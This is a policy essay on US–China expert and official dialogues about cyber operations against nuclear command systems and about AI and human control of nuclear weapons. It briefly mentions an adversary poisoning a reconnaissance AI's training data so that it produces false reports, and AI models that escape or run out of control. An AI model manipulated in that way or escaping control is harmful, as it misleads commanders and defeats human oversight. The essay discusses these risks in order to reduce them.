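In the Taiwan example, the policy check would have made someone ask in advance how Chinese leaders would interpret the intrusion if they found it during a standoff. That question is easy to miss because secrecy in both countries keeps cyber operators and nuclear specialists apart.

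The group also explored a pledge not to enter the core of the other side's NC3, but each country would want to protect its core systems without revealing what they are. In the most ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a general description of the core, which might cover command posts, warning systems, the weapons themselves and the links between them. Alternatively, each could give the other a list of systems that were off limits. The least demanding version involves no description or list. A country that found an intruder in a core system would notify the government it suspected, which would have to withdraw, offer a reassuring explanation or, if it was innocent, help find the culprit.

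Notification might have stopped the Taiwan example from getting worse, but it would also have revealed to the Americans that China could detect them and considered this network vital. Perkovich and colleagues added that any version of the pledge could be limited to peacetime. That would make a pledge easier to accept, but the pledge would lapse once fighting began, when attacks on dual-use systems become most likely.

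A further commitment was that, in a conflict, only the authority that could approve the use of nuclear weapons could approve a deliberate attack on the other side's nuclear forces or its nuclear command, control and communications. Top leaders had always kept that decision for themselves, but it was unclear whether they did so for cyber attacks.

The two countries could also agree not to attack satellites used for early warning and other strategic purposes. The ban might cover every kind of attack or only cyber attacks. It could also prohibit feeding a satellite false signals while still permitting jamming. Such an agreement would be narrower than a pledge about all of NC3, but neither side would have to reveal which systems belong to its NC3.

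Everyone in the group worried about third parties. A third party could pose as China or the United States, and either country could pose as a third party or use proxies. The proposed remedy was for each government to control groups that acted under its direction, worked from its territory or used tools it had developed, and to restrain allies it had influence over.

The group suggested using the existing hotline between the two defence ministries for urgent messages. It also suggested that the two countries' computer emergency response teams share warnings about threats with strategic consequences, and that the militaries extend a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air to cover cyber operations. However, the two sides had suspended their joint staff dialogue in 2018, and a working group on cyber security had collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers.

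### Where the two sides split

Chinese participants generally welcomed the pledge not to intrude. They believed it would reduce the pressure on China to expand its nuclear arsenal and to keep its forces on higher alert. Most of the Americans found it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and did not want to give up a means of preventing escalation. They also doubted that China would keep the pledge, and nobody had a good way to verify compliance.

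The positions were reversed on third parties. American experts thought Chinese action against them would help build trust, but Chinese experts doubted that commitments to such action were feasible in the political climate of the time.

What each side stood to lose helps explain its preferences. Chinese participants doubted that China could mount an effective cyber attack on American NC3, so China would have given up little under a ban, while the Americans would have given up something they valued. The Americans offered a more modest alternative, in which each country would study the risks of its own operations in secret and run exercises on how they might go wrong.

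The participants all agreed that the two governments should quickly begin talks on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the Chinese participants worried that the stronger country would gain more from talking. Washington wanted Beijing to acknowledge that it had offensive cyber capabilities, while Beijing wanted Washington to acknowledge its superiority and the threat this posed to China's ability to retaliate. The lack of an agreed definition of strategic stability made agreement harder. Perkovich and colleagues advised against making these acknowledgments a condition for talks.

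### Reception and official uptake

The co-authors promoted different parts of the work. Lu told the South China Morning Post that a legal ban on cyber attacks against each other's nuclear systems would be the best solution but very hard to verify. Lyu suggested adding the subject to existing talks. In their Defense One article, *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, Perkovich and Levite called for closer supervision by political leaders and did not mention a ban. They also wanted independent "red teams" to assess sensitive operations, because the people who propose an operation should not review it.

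Five years later, the effect on relations between the governments looked small. Jiang Tianjiao, who takes part in Track 2 talks on strategic stability, wrote in 2026 that the points raised "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* mentions two later official steps. The two countries' leaders committed to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but this commitment covers decisions to use the weapons and does not address who may enter the networks behind them. In November 2025 China published an arms control white paper with its first chapter on outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence. The white paper gave the subject more official weight in Beijing, but as a statement by one government it fell short of the mutual restraint the group had in mind.

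Mistrust over cyber operations continued. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time service since 2022, and Washington also accused China of hacking. Jiang nevertheless recommended a narrower version of the 2021 pledge, in which each country would promise not to attack artificial intelligence systems in the other's NC3.

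Jiang's verdict applies to what the two governments have done together. The 2021 group designed its oversight checks so that each country could adopt them alone and in complete secrecy, so outsiders could not know whether either had done so.

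## Talks on artificial intelligence and human control of nuclear weapons

In 2020, in his chapter of the volume that Roberts edited, Li complained that the nuclear dialogues had neglected artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that several new technologies were "casting their shadows over the nuclear domain" and might already have complicated the usual calculations about stability. He named space and cyber technology, AI, missile defence and "supersonic vehicles", by which he probably meant hypersonic weapons. Participants had often discussed missile defence, he said, but had given the others little or no attention.

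In the same volume, Yao lists AI and possible rules for its military use among the subjects the two sides did discuss. She also recalls that they explored whether the no-first-use principle could apply to cyberspace and outer space. Both accounts can be right if AI was on the agenda but got little time, or if it came up at meetings Li missed.

By then a separate group at Li's university was already discussing AI weapons with Americans. Its leaders kept the talks confidential until December 2020, the month his chapter came out.

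### The first-mover argument

Li wanted the two countries to talk about these technologies because he thought fear was driving the competition. Many governments and experts worry that if a rival gets a technology first, they will fall further and further behind. Li wrote that the competition is unnecessary if the first mover's advantage turns out to be small. He expected dialogue to help both sides understand these anxieties and perhaps ease them.

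To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose a country loses 3 units, in money and skipped safety tests, by rushing a military AI system into service. If the first mover gets a large and lasting lead, rushing is worth 10, either because the country pulls ahead or because it avoids falling behind. If the lead is small, rushing is worth only 1. A country that knows the lead is small won't rush, since it would lose 3 to gain 1. It would make that choice without a promise from its rival, so there would be no treaty to enforce.

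But neither country would know for certain whether being first would bring a large advantage. With the same numbers, a government that sees a 25% chance of one should still rush, because it can expect to gain 3.25 units and lose 3. Talks that left both governments 75% sure that the race was pointless would therefore not stop it. Even that would be hard to achieve, because most of the evidence about what a military AI system can do is secret, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to tell its rival that being first doesn't matter.

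Li's work also suggests the advantage could be large where nuclear weapons are concerned. In his 2021 essay, he worried that AI image recognition would help the United States find China's mobile missiles. Qi Haotian raises a similar concern in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi fears that better reconnaissance could tempt the stronger country to try to remove the other's second-strike capability, while the weaker one might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

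Qi also doubts that fear is the only motive. He thinks both countries hope to use AI to shift the balance in their own favour, rather than merely preserve the status quo. Talks that eased the fear of falling behind would not affect this ambition.

Talks might still help on narrow questions, though Li did not claim they would settle the matter. Specialists could, for example, compare how well AI finds mobile launchers in commercial satellite images without revealing anything about their own countries' systems. That would help both governments judge one of the advantages they fear most.

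### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Li's university, Tsinghua, held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security through its security centre, CISS, with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, chaired CISS. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings. The two sides first met in Beijing on October 23, 2019, and again in Munich in February 2020, before the pandemic moved the talks online, according to CISS (2021). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

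After the third round, the two leaders published a pair of essays, Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Allen's half lists the four questions they had worked on:

- Should some targets or places be off limits to AI weapons?
- How can human oversight and proportionate force prevent unintended escalation?
- Should some data be off limits for training, and should countries agree not to corrupt each other's data?
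- What should the two countries do to build international norms?

The experts agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They worried that machine-learning systems fail in ways people don't expect and that the systems' speed could escalate a conflict quickly. As an example, Fu described how another country could contaminate the data used to train a reconnaissance system, causing it to produce false reports that might lead commanders to deploy forces.

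The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. The scale would let negotiators specify what they meant by "human control", which can mean approving every shot or only being able to switch a weapon off. Neither essay dealt with nuclear command. Allen warned that the agreements reflected the views of the experts, not necessarily those of their governments.

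At the fifth round, in October 2021, the participants compared definitions of key military terms and worked through five hypothetical scenarios in which AI or autonomous systems escalated a conflict. They concluded that AI weapons needed safety mechanisms at every stage from development to operation, and that high-risk areas called for particular restraint. Some wanted the project to explain its results to the public. The Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, so military academics were involved in the dialogue from early on.

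The two teams have since published three reports on terminology, including a glossary in August 2024. They used the same method that nuclear scientists had used for their 2008 glossary. The method suits AI at least as well, since AI specialists still disagree about the vocabulary in their own languages.

Li's role in these talks, if any, is undocumented. CISS says that more than 20 people joined the fifth round but names only Fu, Allen, Zhu and the American project lead, Ryan Hass. Fu and Allen do not mention Li. Li is a CISS fellow, but that does not show that he attended.

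Lu Chuanying is a firmer link to Li's earlier work. Lu signed the 2021 cyber paper with Li, Perkovich and colleagues, and later wrote one of the five chapters in the AI project's 2026 report. That chapter is about artificial general intelligence (a system that could learn and reason across many fields), not nuclear command.

Lu's chapter has some bearing on Li's question about first movers. He argues that the United States relies on a few companies to make breakthroughs in the most advanced models, while China concentrates on spreading AI through its industry and public services. If he is right, American policy depends more than Chinese policy on making those breakthroughs first. But the two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the heads of leading Chinese AI companies now also talk publicly about building general intelligence.

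### The 2024 statement on human control

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it internationally. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026), a fellow at CISS, describes the statement more broadly, as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", and calls it a clear red line. The narrower description is safer because a commitment about the decision to use a weapon doesn't cover the software that processes radar warnings or recommends targets. The commitment also gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing.

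It is unclear whether the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue led to the statement. Its experts had agreed on human oversight in 2020, four years before the statement, and its leaders had held high office and had government contacts. Its glossary appeared three months before the presidents met. However, the 2020 agreement was about AI weapons in general, and both governments had other sources for the idea.

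The Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 already required weapon designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording is so close to the experts' phrase that the government could easily have influenced the dialogue, rather than the reverse. Qi notes that China had repeatedly argued that military AI should remain under human control. The Geneva meeting also gave officials a direct channel. Because the two governments already held similar views, they could have written a short statement without help from academics.

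Sun says that Track 2 keeps communication going and builds a consensus among experts that "can eventually support official talks". His CISS colleague Xiao Qian says that it reduces misunderstanding. Neither claims that it produced the presidents' statement. An official's recollection or a draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators would be much better evidence than the similar wording. The dialogue may well have made officials more comfortable with the idea, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

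### The 2026 intergovernmental dialogue

Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, and at the end of August Xiao was still urging the governments to move ahead with it. Her article in Foreign Policy, republished by CISS as Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, suggested a joint technical working group and designated emergency contact points for serious AI failures.

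Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

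During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The agreement came less than four weeks after Xiao's article, but the same caution applies as with the 2024 statement, since the governments had been preparing for talks since May.

Even after three expert reports on terminology, the two sides used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence".

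The plans for the November round had little to do with nuclear weapons. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, expected the talks to cover how to classify risks, how to include more countries, and which incidents each country should report when models escape or run out of control.

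Officials responsible for trade and finance are also unlikely to know much about early-warning radars. Xiao points out that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while only governments have the authority to manage a crisis. In 2011 Li wanted to educate missile officers so that they could hold serious talks with Americans. For talks on AI in nuclear command, somebody would now have to bring together AI researchers, nuclear specialists and the officials who run the dialogue.

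Like Li in 2020, Xiao complains that Chinese and American scientists have fewer chances to meet and worry that attending a meeting could cause trouble with later travel. She recommends online sessions or meetings in third countries.

When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, an example of the anxiety Li had described. The announced subjects do not include whether that lead is worth the risk, which would be close to the discussion Li had proposed.

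Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a television interview the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and an interview with an official from one side is weak evidence of what both presidents promised.

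On the same day, the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a "Peace Declaration". According to People's Daily's *习近平主席的深圳APEC时间* (2026), they had discussed "strategic stability" in relations between major powers, wording that recalls the broader Chinese usage of the term.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, proposed that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The second round of the AI dialogue was still due that month.

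### Proposals for AI in nuclear command

A rule requiring human involvement is easy to satisfy. For example, one American AI system might sort satellite data and report that Chinese mobile missiles are leaving their bases to prepare an attack. A second system might then draw up a list of responses, and the president, with ten minutes to decide, might pick the first response. A human would have made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but software would have determined almost everything the president knew and every option on the list.

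Qi is describing this kind of problem when he writes that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button". AI is entering at many points in a long chain of people and machines, where it can shorten the time for a decision or pass on an error that nobody can trace. Xiao adds that a government might mistake another country's technical failure for a deliberate attack. For example, if a Chinese warning system misclassified a rocket launch, Beijing could raise its alert level, and Washington would see the higher alert but not the error behind it.

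Sun's main suggestion is to divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps and assess the risk of using AI at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and would lose some benefits. He suggests that the two countries instead agree on particular uses that neither will allow.

He doesn't say what those uses should be, but the method would probably separate some easy cases from the hard ones. Software that detects a faulty sensor could make a false alarm less likely, while software that could send a launch order without human confirmation would plainly violate the 2024 principle. The difficult cases are in between, especially the systems leaders would use to judge whether an attack has begun.

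Sun also proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and taking it to the United Nations. He suggests extending it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, which Track 2 experts would begin identifying. For now, though, he advises both governments to build on the principle they have already accepted and not to rush into detailed military talks, because nuclear systems are too secret and trust is too low.

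This caution is sensible, but it puts off the hardest problem, which is verification. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a military can change the software in a command post after they leave, and neither country is likely to let foreigners examine that software anyway. Jiang's proposal that each side promise not to attack AI systems in the other's NC3 would not require inspections, though each would still have to trust the other to keep out of networks it can't see.

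Allen argued in 2020 that the two countries should agree on limits early, because militaries would be less willing to remove AI once they had built it into their systems and plans. Most AI weapons were still immature then. Six years later, Qi writes that both countries have integrated AI widely into their weapons and support systems, though he still considers its battlefield use relatively limited in scope.
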